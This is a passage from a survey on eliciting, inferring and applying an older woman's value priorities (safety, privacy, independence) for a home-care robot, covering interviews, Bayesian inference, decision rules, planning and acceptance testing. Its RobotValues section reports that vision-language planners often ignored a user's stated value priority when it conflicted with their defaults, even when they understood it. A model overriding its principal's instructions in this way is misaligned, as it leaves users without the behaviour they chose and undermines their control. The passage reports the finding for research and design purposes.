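A poster from the same group, *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, calls the results contradictory and mentions possible differences in procedure. The number of corrections is also a doubtful measure of accuracy, because a tired person makes few corrections. Kastelein observed fatigue, and some people chose "Neutral" when they didn't understand a question. An interface should therefore offer "I don't understand" as a separate answer.

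One result from these projects supports asking about particular situations. Mendez (2023), in *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning*, asked 15 people 56 questions each. When the questions added a context, such as a party, total ratings of the healthier actions fell on every value.

### Deliberating in a group

In value deliberation, people rank several options, discuss the values behind them and rank the options again. Pigmans developed the process in a doctoral thesis at Delft to promote mutual understanding rather than agreement. It uses a Borda count to combine the individual rankings. An option gets one point for each first place, two for each second place and so on, and the option with the lowest total comes first.

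Researchers tried the process online with two panels of experts on autonomous weapons. The 14 participants came from the Dutch defence ministry, research, policy, industry and an NGO, and 12 gave usable answers. In the scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives, and it detects movement behind a rock. Before the meeting, participants wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each option and ranked the options. At the meeting, they marked the values relevant to each option on a list of 16 and said whether the option threatened or promoted each one. They then discussed the values and ranked the options again.

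| Option | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the soldiers and do nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Recognise weapons, then ask permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Identify the people by face with 99% confidence, then ask permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| Recognise weapons, then attack automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Identify the people by face with 99% confidence, then attack automatically | 5 | 4 |
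| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The two automatic attacks swapped places in the ranking after the discussion. Some participants said they had changed their ranking on purpose, but most said they hadn't changed it or hadn't meant to. The discussion may have influenced them without their noticing, and one participant said it had changed how she read the options. But no comparison panel ranked the options twice without a discussion, and with only 12 people, two adjacent options could easily swap places anyway.

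Part of the disagreement concerned facts. A computer vision expert thought 99 per cent confidence was too uncertain, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable. The panels also ranked options rather than values. They produced an unordered set of relevant values, including safety, proportionality and meaningful human control, so a robot would still have no order of priority among them. Several participants found that values such as necessity and precaution were missing from the list.

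A household could use the discussion, but it should be careful about how it combines people's rankings. Suppose the woman ranks privacy first, independence second and safety third. Her husband ranks safety, privacy, independence, and her nurse ranks safety, independence, privacy. If the household adds up the ranks and the lowest total wins, safety gets 5, privacy 6 and independence 7, so the value she put last comes first. Majority votes can also produce a cycle, even when each person's ranking is consistent. If the husband ranked independence, safety, privacy and the nurse safety, privacy, independence, then two of the three people would put privacy before independence, two independence before safety, and two safety before privacy. For decisions about the woman's own bathroom, the family can discuss their reasons together, but she should then rank the values again herself, and the robot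 should use that second ranking.

### A script for the home-care robot

This script covers one scene and three values. It draws on the findings above, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Someone other than the husband should ask the questions, because calling him is one of the options in dispute.

1. Explain what the answers are for. "Sometimes the robot has to act when you can't answer it. I'd like to know what should come first for you then. You can change your answers later."
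2. Lay out three cards and check the meanings. "Safety means not getting hurt. Privacy means being left alone. Independence means doing things yourself. Would you put any of these differently? Is anything missing?" Write down her words, and add a card for anything new.
3. Describe the scene. "It's morning and you're on your way to the bathroom. You're holding on to the wall, and you haven't asked for help."
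4. Ask about each pair. "At that moment, which should come first, your privacy or your safety? You can also say that they matter equally, that it depends, that you don't know, or that the question isn't clear." Record "equally" as a tie and "I don't know" as an open pair. Reword an unclear question.
5. If she says that it depends, ask: "What does it depend on?" She might say that it depends on whether she can stand by herself. Then ask: "If you can, which comes first? And if you can't?" Put the other pairs to her for both cases too. Check that the robot can detect the difference, and ask: "What should it assume when it can't tell?"
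6. Look for a cycle in each case. If there is one, read her the answers and ask: "Were you picturing the same thing each time? Is there one you'd turn round?" If she keeps them all, leave those pairs open.
7. Settle what happens with open pairs. "If the robot doesn't know which of these comes first, should it speak to you through the door, wait, or call your husband?"
8. Read the answers back as behaviour. "If you can stand by yourself, the robot will stay outside, even though you might fall. If you can't, it will come in. Is that what you want?" If it isn't, ask which part is wrong and return to that pair.

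Step 5 gives her a chance to mention on the quiet afternoon a condition that she might otherwise discover only after the robot has left her holding on to the wall. Her record might then look like this:

| Situation in the bathroom | Ordering | Open pairs |
|---|---|---|
| She can stand by herself | Privacy, then independence, then safety | None |
| She can't stand by herself | Safety before privacy and before independence | Privacy and independence; if only these conflict, speak through the door |
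| The robot can't tell | As if she can't stand by herself | As above |

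## Inferring priorities from choices, reasons and behaviour

An interview with three cards relies on the woman's own account of her priorities. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, object that people asked directly about their values often give incomplete, hypothetical answers that don't match what they do. If the woman says that privacy comes first in the bathroom but calls the robot in on three mornings out of four, the robot has some reason to doubt her ordering. Liscio and colleagues conclude that a system should infer values from behaviour, by which they mean people's actions and the reasons they give for them.

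But people's actions have causes other than their values, such as habit, a slip or the lack of an alternative. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues also report the criticism that inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer goals from behaviour, can't work out a person's values and how rationally she acts on them at the same time. If the woman calls her husband every morning, she may put safety first, or she may put independence first and keep giving in. Watching more such mornings won't show which is true, so the robot has to assume something about how well she acts on her values, or ask her.

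In one account, value inference has three steps: identifying the values that matter in a context, estimating how each person prioritises them, and aggregating the results for a group. For a robot that serves one woman, most of the difficulty is in estimating her priorities.

### How a choice narrows the weights

The usual tool for estimation is a random-utility model. It gives each option a utility u, which is a weighted sum of how well the option serves each value, and it assumes that people usually pick the option with the higher utility, but not always. The chance that a person chooses option a over option b is

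P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

If the two utilities are equal, the chance that the person chooses a is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if a's utility is higher by 1, and to 98 per cent if it is higher by 4. The model therefore allows for mistakes, mostly when the utilities are close.

Suppose the robot considers whether the woman is privacy-first, independence-first or safety-first. Each description gives the named value a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. The robot starts by treating the three descriptions as equally likely. The woman then makes three choices on different mornings. A designer has scored each option from 1 to 5 on privacy, independence and safety, in that order.

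| Morning | She chooses | She turns down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot waits outside (5, 5, 1) | Robot comes in (1, 1, 5) |
| 2 | Robot walks beside her, camera on, without touching her (1, 5, 3) | Robot holds her arm, camera off (5, 1, 3) |
| 3 | Robot stays back until she calls (3, 5, 1) | Robot supports her at every step (3, 1, 5) |

For a privacy-first woman, waiting outside has a utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 and coming in has 1.8. The difference is 2.4, so she would choose waiting 92 per cent of the time. The percentage is the same for an independence-first woman, but a safety-first woman would choose waiting only 31 per cent of the time. The robot then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying its belief in each description by the percentage for that description and rescaling the results to add up to 100.

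| | Privacy-first | Independence-first | Safety-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After morning 1 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| After morning 2 | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| After morning 3 | 10% | 86% | 4% |

Three choices have made one description much more likely than the others, but a single different choice could have changed this result. If she had accepted support on the third morning, the probabilities would be 23, 38 and 39 per cent, and the robot would have learned little from the three choices.

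The first choice is evidence against safety-first but doesn't distinguish privacy-first from independence-first, because waiting outside is better than coming in by 4 points on both privacy and independence. Even if she made that choice a hundred times, the two descriptions would still be tied. Some pairs provide no evidence about her priorities. If one option is 2 points better on every value, its utility is 2 higher under any weights that add up to 1, so all three women would choose it 88 per cent of the time. Such a pair can still be used to check that she understood the question.

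The calculation also depends on the designer's scores being right. If the woman thinks that a robot walking beside her with its camera on hardly affects her privacy, her second choice is much weaker evidence of how she values independence than it appears from the table.

### Choosing the next question

After the first morning, the most useful question is one that a woman who puts privacy first would answer differently from a woman who puts independence first. Choosing each question based on earlier answers is called active learning. It should need fewer questions than asking at random, which matters when the person is old or tired. Siebert and colleagues, whose study of written reasons appears below, cite a 2018 paper by Zintgraf and colleagues on ordered preference elicitation for decisions with several objectives.

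Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), tested two common versions of active learning. One picks the pair closest to a tie under the current best estimate of the person's weights. The other is Bayesian and picks the pair whose answer is expected to give the most information about the weights, so it looks for pairs where different plausible weights predict different choices. The two methods can pick different pairs because a pair may be close to a tie under every plausible set of weights, in which case the answer would be close to random and wouldn't help identify the right set.

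Both versions assume that the person's preferences are stable, that the model has the right form, and that her answers aren't too noisy. Keswani and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold for moral judgments. They cite a study of kidney allocation in which people chose between patients in ten daily sessions of 60 comparisons each. For many participants, the weights that best explained their choices changed from session to session. When the researchers repeated certain comparisons, 10 to 18 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual one.

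A simulation tested how much this matters. Simulated people answered up to 50 comparisons, and each method was scored on how well it predicted their answers to 1,000 other comparisons. The baseline chose its questions at random.

| Problem | What happened to active learning |
|---|---|
| Preferences change partway through | With 5 features per case, the Bayesian version recovered and overtook random questions. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both versions often did no better than random questions, or did worse |
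| The model has the wrong form, for example because the person uses if-then rules | Little or no advantage when the mismatch was large |
| Noise in the answer, with stable weights behind it | The Bayesian version stayed ahead even when noise was high |
| Noise in the weights themselves | No advantage in most cases |

Active learning does badly when a person changes her mind, because it has chosen its questions based on answers that no longer apply. If the woman started by thinking about privacy in general and only later pictured herself falling, the robot may use its remaining questions to refine weights she no longer holds. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some early answers or giving recent ones more weight, but this requires the designer to know that the early answers are unstable. The home-care robot could sensibly include a few random questions and repeat some old ones to help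 it detect a change.

The simulations involved no real people, so they don't measure how often active learning would fail with actual users. In the simulations, the method was least reliable with many features and few questions, which is when an efficient questionnaire would be most useful.

### When the choice and the reason disagree

A person's stated reasons can reveal which value was behind a choice when the choice alone fits more than one. If the woman says "I didn't want it watching me" after the first morning, the robot can tell that she was protecting her privacy rather than her independence. But a stated reason can also contradict the choice, so the robot needs a rule for deciding which of the two to rely on.

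In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) give a person's stated reasons priority over her choices when the two conflict. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Someone who never mentions privacy when explaining her decisions probably doesn't value it much, even if her choices protect it.

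Their data came from a consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân in spring 2020. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options for energy policy and could explain each choice in writing. Four annotators marked the values in these explanations. The researchers kept five of these values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They also built a table of which values each option serves, counting a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations for that option mentioned it.

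They then compared several ways of turning this material into a ranking for each person:

| Method | How it ranks the values |
|---|---|
| Choices only | Each value gets the points of every option it is relevant to |
| Reasons only | Each value gets one point per mention |
| Reasons as tie-breakers | A value the person mentioned beats a tied value that she didn't |
| Reasons over choices | If she mentions a value that her choices rank below others, the others stop counting for that option |
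| Reasons across options | If she gives different values as reasons for different options, each counts only for the option where she gave it |
| Combined | The last two methods in turn, starting with reasons across options, and then the tie-breaker |

Suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting inhabitants organise their own energy and 40 to energy storage. She explains only the first choice, saying that neighbours should work together. The table lists all five values as relevant to the first option, but only cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination as relevant to storage. Those three values therefore get 100 points each, while leadership and cooperation get 60 each. Because cooperation is the only value she mentioned, the method treats the table as wrong for her and stops counting the three higher-scoring values towards the first option. This leaves them with 40 points each. Cooperation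 and leadership are tied at 60, and the tie-breaker puts cooperation first.

To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the subject read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values each person put first. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgments 3.31 times as well as choices alone. "Reasons only" and "reasons over choices" were also among the best, while "reasons across options" did slightly worse than choices alone.

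The improvement is large partly because the choice-only method was weak. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so that method put it first, or tied for first, for everybody. The evaluators also read the explanations, which probably favoured methods that rely on explanations. The two evaluators gave the same answer in only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. So the study supports using reasons alongside choices, but it doesn't establish that reasons are more accurate than choices when the two conflict.

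People also give reasons that sound better than their real ones. The woman might say she called her husband because the robot is slow, when she was actually frightened. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend working with the person to investigate a mismatch. In their example, a software agent finds that the values it has inferred for a woman called Amber seem to differ from everyone else's. The list may lack a value she cares about, the agent may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that her values differ from the group's. The agent asks her about a particular choice and shows her which values it found in her arguments. The home-care robot could do the same, but it would need to word its questions carefully, since Chen and colleagues found that people dislike being probed for reasons after a lapse.

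### Learning what a value means and how much it weighs

The random-utility example assumed that someone had scored each option on each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn those scores too. It divides the problem into learning what each value means in a setting, called the value's grounding, and learning how a particular person weighs the values.

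They illustrate the division with two driving routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway, even though the city route is faster and speed matters more to her. A weight means little without the scale it applies to, because changing the units can change the choice. If the efficiency scores were doubled, the totals would be −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the motorway, and with the same weights she would take the city route.

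Their procedure has two stages:

1. For each value, a neural network receives pairs of action sequences, such as two routes, with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one serves that value than the other. It learns a score for each single step, so that the totals reproduce those numbers. The numbers come from the same logistic formula as the random-utility model, but here they measure the strength of a difference and not the chance of a choice.
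2. For each person, the algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and works out how someone with those weights would behave. It compares how often that imaginary person takes each action in each situation with how often the real one does, and adjusts the weights until the two match.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this in two simulated worlds. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (putting rescue ahead of almost everything else). In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned meanings of these values ranked pairs of action sequences correctly more than 98 per cent of the time for the firefighter and every time for the drivers.

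The algorithm also recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002. For some drivers it found the wrong weights, although those weights still produced the right routes. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so several sets of weights explain the same trips. The estimated weights still predicted this driver's preferences between random pairs of routes 95 per cent of the time.

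In the same way, a robot with the wrong weights for privacy and independence could behave correctly at the bathroom door for months and then make a mistake in the kitchen. Good predictions in familiar situations are therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned her priorities.

The tests were also easier than a household would be, because the simulated people acted on their values consistently and the algorithm learned the weights from their complete decision rules, not from a sample of what they did. The method assumes that everyone in a setting roughly agrees on what each value means, which may be reasonable for fuel consumption but is doubtful for independence, which can mean many things.

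### Inferring values from what people accept

A robot can also propose an action and see whether the person accepts it. Ciupinska, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot*, used this approach to measure values without a questionnaire. The robot iCub described to participants 30 domestic scenarios with actions that violated privacy, freedom or social norms to different degrees. Participants were most willing to accept violations of freedom, then of privacy, then of social norms. The order was the same when a human described the scenarios.

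They conclude that people tend to put social norms before other principles. This conclusion holds only if the violations were equally serious in all three groups, since a small restriction of someone's freedom is easier to accept than a gross breach of manners. A pattern across participants is also at most a starting guess about one person. A robot that assumed this woman cared little about her freedom might well take over the things she most wants to do for herself.

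People also took longer to respond as the violations became more severe, which the researchers interpreted as greater mental effort. Hesitation may therefore reflect the severity of a proposed violation rather than two options being nearly equal.

Acceptance is also weak evidence because people may go along with a robot out of trust. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) models a person who follows the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to her trust, and otherwise chooses by the random-utility formula. Suppose her trust is 0.8. If her values would lead her to choose the recommended action 70 per cent of the time by herself, she accepts it 94 per cent of the time. If they would lead her to choose it only 30 per cent of the time, she still accepts it 86 per cent of the time. Her acceptance is therefore very weak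 evidence of her values. A refusal is rarer but more informative, because it is more than twice as likely in the second case (14 per cent against 6).

### Whether adapting to a person's values helps

Bhat and Shi used this model to test whether people trust a robot more when it adopts their values. The 54 participants, all students, played a soldier searching a town on a screen. At each of 40 sites, the system recommended either sending in an armoured robot, which took about 15 seconds, or entering without it, which reduced the soldier's health if a gunman was inside. The participants made the final decision. They weighed health against time, so the values were goals in a game rather than moral commitments.

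Each participant completed three missions, each with a different system. One system didn't learn the person's weights. Another learned them to predict what the person would do, but used its own weights when making recommendations. The third learned the person's weights and adopted them. In the first experiment, the learning started from an estimate based on earlier participants, and in the second it started with no information about people's preferences.

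| | No learning | Learns but keeps its own weights | Learns and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1), informed start | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust (0 to 1), uninformed start | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations accepted out of 40, uninformed start | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance score, uninformed start | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With an uninformed start, adapting clearly increased trust. People also felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. Actual performance did not differ significantly, although the University of Michigan's press page about the study, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, claims that it improved. With an informed start, adapting made no significant difference to trust, and people were less willing to rely on the adaptive system than on the one that didn't learn. Bhat and Shi suggest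 that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive system seem unpredictable.

Trust in the system that didn't learn was also much lower in the second experiment (0.42) than in the first (0.73). That system never updates its estimate, so its fixed weights were presumably further from what the students wanted in the second experiment. If so, adapting helped largely because it corrected a poor starting point. An interview with the woman would give the home-care robot a better starting point, so inferring her priorities from her choices would add less, except where her behaviour doesn't match the ordering she states.

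In simulations for a follow-up paper, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), matching the person's values was important for trust when the task was risky overall. The algorithm in the original experiments treats a person's preferences as fixed, but the Michigan page notes that they might change. For example, someone who is running out of time may start to accept more risk.

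## Turning the ordering into decisions and testing that the robot obeys it

The robot now has an ordering for the bathroom, which the woman stated or the robot inferred from her choices. To act on it, the robot also needs a score for how well each option serves each value and a decision rule that combines the scores with the ordering. The scores and the rule can each change what the robot does.

In the interview, she put safety first but didn't rank privacy against independence. Suppose she has since put privacy before independence, and a designer has scored the robot's three options from 0 to 1 for the case where she can't stand by herself (the scores here are invented).

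| Option | Safety | Privacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help her in the bathroom | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wait outside | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Call her husband | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### One ordering, three different actions

Under a strict lexicographic rule, as *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (2022) describes it, the agent examines the options on one attribute at a time, in order of importance. Helping has the highest safety score, so the rule eliminates the other two options immediately and the robot goes in. Privacy and independence would not affect the choice even if calling scored 0.89 on safety.

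The decision then depends heavily on an estimated score. A designer can soften the rule with a tolerance, which keeps every option that scores close enough to the best. With a tolerance of 0.15 on safety, calling remains an option because its score of 0.8 is within 0.15 of the best score, 0.9. Calling is better than helping on privacy, so the robot calls the husband.

A weighted rule multiplies each score by the value's weight and adds up the results. The woman gave an order and no weights, so someone has to supply them. One common choice is rank-order-centroid weights, for which *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) gives the formula. The weight of the item ranked r out of n is

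w(r) = (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

For three values this gives weights of 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111, the average of all the weights that fit the ordering. But 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 also fit it.

| Decision rule | What the robot does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strict lexicographic | Helps | Highest safety score |
| Lexicographic, tolerance of 0.15 on safety | Calls | Close enough on safety, better on privacy |
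| Rank-order-centroid weights | Calls | 0.683, against 0.639 for helping and 0.628 for waiting |
| Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 | Waits | 0.731, against 0.602 for calling and 0.471 for helping |

So the same ordering can lead the robot to go in, stay outside or phone someone. A family that reads "safety first" in her record can't tell which the robot will do.

Adding up each option's scores from the most important value down is a quick way to check whether the ordering settles a case. The running totals are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 for helping, 0.5, 1.3 and 2.2 for waiting, and 0.8, 1.3 and 1.8 for calling. If one option had the highest total at every step, the robot would choose it under the strict rule and under any weights that fit the ordering. Here helping leads at the first step and waiting at the last, so the robot needs more information from her than the ordering.

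She is unlikely to know that her tolerance is 0.15. An interviewer can ask whether she would accept a slightly higher risk of a fall to keep the robot out of the bathroom, and then find out what "slightly" means to her, perhaps by asking how many minutes she would wait for her husband. The designer has to turn her answer into a number and tell her how the robot would behave with that setting.

Tolerances can also make the robot change its choice when it gains an option it doesn't use. Suppose it gains a fourth option, taking her to the toilet in a wheelchair, which scores 0.97 on safety and 0.1 on privacy. Options now need at least 0.82 on safety, which rules out calling. Helping beats the wheelchair on privacy, so the robot switches from calling to helping.

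Very uneven weights can produce the same decision as the strict rule in a single case. For example, the robot helps when the weights are 0.8 on safety, 0.15 on privacy and 0.05 on independence. But weights can't replace the strict rule in general. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward number can represent a strict priority, so the planner has to keep the values as separate, ordered quantities.

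The scores matter as much as the rule. The designer gave helping 0.3 on independence because he took independence to mean her doing things herself. Under the HRI Value Compass definition, needing other people less, he might have given it 0.9. Helping would then total 0.706 with the centroid weights and beat calling, even though her ordering had not changed.

Whoever sets up the robot should therefore ask the person for the decision rule and the scores as well as the ordering, or at least tell her what they are. The triage simulation by van der Waa and colleagues used its own scoring rule, described in a later section.

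### Planning over several uncertain steps

So far the robot has made one choice with known results, but a robot that follows an ordering one step at a time can get stuck later. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), researchers steered a robot away from lawns, which is an ordinary preference and not a moral value. The average distance it travelled on grass fell from 9.24 to 2.60 metres per run, and the number of runs that avoided grass entirely rose from 17.3 to 49.3 out of 60. But in three runs the steering led the robot into a dead end that looked good locally, where the way out was over a pavement it couldn't climb. A home-care robot could get stuck in a similar way if it backed out of the bathroom to protect the woman's privacy and let the door lock behind it.

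Orderings that change with the situation can also trap a robot in a loop. Suppose safety comes first in the hallway and privacy first in the bathroom. The robot goes in to prevent a fall, comes out to protect her privacy, and goes in again. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) addresses these loops for objectives like travel time and road surface. Its algorithm makes a plan for each context, joins the plans, and looks for places from which the robot can never reach its goal. If it finds any, it recalculates the plans for the least important contexts first and changes the others only if it must. It will find a plan without such traps if one exists. But someone has to rank the contexts, and the interviewer would also have to ask the woman whether the bathroom doorway counts as bathroom or hallway.

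*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) shows in detail how a machine can apply a ranking when an action's outcome is uncertain. Its Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process ranks moral theories, such as utilitarianism or an absolute ban on stealing, rather than a user's values.

A Markov decision process describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state at each time. Kolker and colleagues add a weak lexicographic ordering of moral theories, in which two theories share a rank if the stakeholders have no preference between them or are unsure. Each theory has its own measure of outcomes, which may be a number, such as a penalty for each death, or a yes-or-no value, such as whether someone broke the law.

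To compare policies, they use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, explain it with a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses has nothing, but can still defend the decision, because the chance was a good one. Someone who took the apple can't defend it as well, because they passed up that chance. In the 2025 version the planner does this for whole policies:

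1. It lists the ways each policy could turn out, with their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, it looks for objections under each theory. An objection stands if another policy could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects beforehand. Bad luck alone isn't enough.
3. It discards an objection if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that still face objections, counting an outcome more than once if it faces several. This total is the policy's non-acceptability, and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest.

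The test case is an old dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In a small version that lasts two hours, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying each hour he waits, so his probability of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. Under utilitarianism, each death scores −10, so the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

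If we compare just these two policies, the ranking of the theories decides the result:

| Ranking | Non-acceptability of stealing | Non-acceptability of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism first | 0 | 0.84 | Steal |
| Ban on stealing first | 1 or more | 0 | Wait |
| Equal | 1 or more | 0.84 | Wait |

Waiting gets 0.84 because that is the chance that Hal dies after passing up the better prospect. Stealing gets at least 1 because it breaks the ban whatever the outcome.

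Kolker and colleagues ran a larger version with 10-minute steps, a chance of arrest, and the option of leaving money for Carla. They split utilitarianism into one theory that counts only Hal's welfare and another that counts only Carla's.

| Ranking | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steals | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steals | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Waits at home | 0 |
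| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and the ban on stealing equal | Steals | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare equal with a rule that allows stealing with compensation, Carla's welfare second | Steals and leaves the larger sum | 0.147 |

An "absolute" ban did not stop the theft when it was only tied for first place, presumably because many attempts fail before Hal takes anything. People who rank two values equally should know that the robot may sacrifice either one. Kolker and colleagues credit the compensation rule with lowering non-acceptability from 0.237 to 0.147, but that run also moved Carla's welfare down a rank, which may explain part of the drop.

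The row that puts Carla first shows how harsh a strict ordering becomes when outcomes are uncertain. Any risk to her, however small, rules out the theft, no matter how likely Hal is to die. The home-care robot's options will almost never have exactly the same probability of a fall, so if safety strictly comes first, the robot will almost never consider privacy. This is probably the best argument for a tolerance. Planning researchers can build one in with slack variables, although *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) left an efficient method for that to future work.

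A designer could probably replace the theories with the woman's safety, privacy and independence, but Kolker and colleagues did not try this. The method also requires a lot of computation as problems grow. The insulin problem took less than a tenth of a second, but it has only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and they recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* and also found that complexity was the most common limitation.

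### Whether a planner follows an instruction

Software that calculates with an explicit rule at least applies it every time. A robot may instead plan with a vision-language model, which receives the priorities as a written instruction and picks an action. *RobotValues*, a set of household scenes by Han and colleagues, tests how well this approach works.

Language models wrote most of the material. Each scene starts from a room, a time of day and the details of a real respondent to the World Values Survey. In one, a robot is clearing a storage area and the owner has stopped to look at mementos in an open box. The language models proposed 17 actions for each scene, one for each value on a list that merges the HRI Value Compass with ten household norms. They then wrote how the people affected might react to each action and worked out from these reactions which value the action puts first.

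Another language model checked the scenes, actions, values and images, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours reviewing the remaining images. They kept 8,707 of the 16,000 scenes, with 59,612 actions in total. On samples of about 100, the automatic checks mostly agreed with two of the researchers, but they did worse on the overall decision to accept a scene, with an F1 score of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The value labels are a language model's estimate of how people would react, since no residents judged the actions.

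Han and colleagues tested ten models from the Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2, Molmo2, RoboBrain2.0, InternVL and RLDX-1 families. Most are small, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Their default choices favoured safety and accommodation over privacy, and also gave high priority to consideration for people's feelings and low priority to protecting sensitive information.

The models were then told to put one value first. They picked a matching action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when their default choice already served that value, but did no better than chance when it didn't. A robot can therefore look obedient for weeks just because its user shares its defaults.

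A model might fail because it misjudges which action serves the requested value, or it might judge correctly and still pick a different action. Han and colleagues separated these two causes by also asking the models which value each action served. Even when a model answered correctly, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16 to 29 per cent of the time.

More specific instructions helped somewhat. Replacing broad norms with descriptions that fit the scene, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", raised accuracy on conflicting instructions in every model, from 19 to 25 per cent on average. Stating which values come last may also help. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which studied text rather than robots, naming a person's low-priority values as well as the high ones raised the correlation between the output and the person's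 profile from 0.295 to 0.363.

Training made a much bigger difference. After Han and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model on 70 per cent of the scenes, its accuracy on conflicting instructions in new scenes rose from 18 to 78 per cent, though it still ignored the instruction more than one time in five. But the new scenes came from the same procedure as the training scenes, and the model improved only from 48 to 54 per cent on a separate test with written replies.

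The benchmark may overstate disobedience a little, because an action can serve two values and the label names only one. It also tests one value at a time, not a whole ordering. Still, these results are a good reason not to rely on a prompt to enforce the ordering. A designer could have the model describe the situation and score the options, and let ordinary software apply the woman's ordering to the scores. The robot would then follow the ordering exactly, although the model could still get the scores wrong.

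### An acceptance test

Before the robot decides anything alone, someone should check that it does what the woman's answers imply. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) treats such a check as a classification problem, in which the tester wants to ask few questions while limiting the risks of passing a misaligned robot and failing an aligned one. The three-part test proposed below draws on the findings above, but nobody has tried it as a whole.

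The tester starts with cases that were not used in the elicitation. The woman says what the robot should do in each case before she sees what it chose, because people who trust a robot tend to accept whatever it proposes. Most of the cases should put her values in conflict with each other and with the robot's defaults. A few should appear twice to check how consistent her answers are. If she answers one in eight of these differently the second time, the tester shouldn't expect the robot to match her every time.

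Suppose there are 20 cases and the robot passes if it matches her in at least 18. A robot that is right 95 per cent of the time would pass about 92 per cent of such tests, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time would still pass 9 per cent. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because a robot that is wrong 14 per cent of the time would get 20 out of 20 about one time in 20. These figures assume that the test cases resemble the ones the robot will meet at home.

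Next, the tester swaps two values in the ordering and runs the cases again, in simulation, so that nobody risks a fall. This is the tracking condition for meaningful human control turned into an experiment. The tester works out beforehand what should change. With the invented scores, the results should be:

| Decision rule | Safety, privacy, independence | Safety and privacy swapped | Privacy and independence swapped |
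|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lexicographic | Helps | Waits | Helps |
| Tolerance of 0.15 on safety | Calls | Waits | Calls |
| Rank-order-centroid weights | Calls | Waits | Calls |

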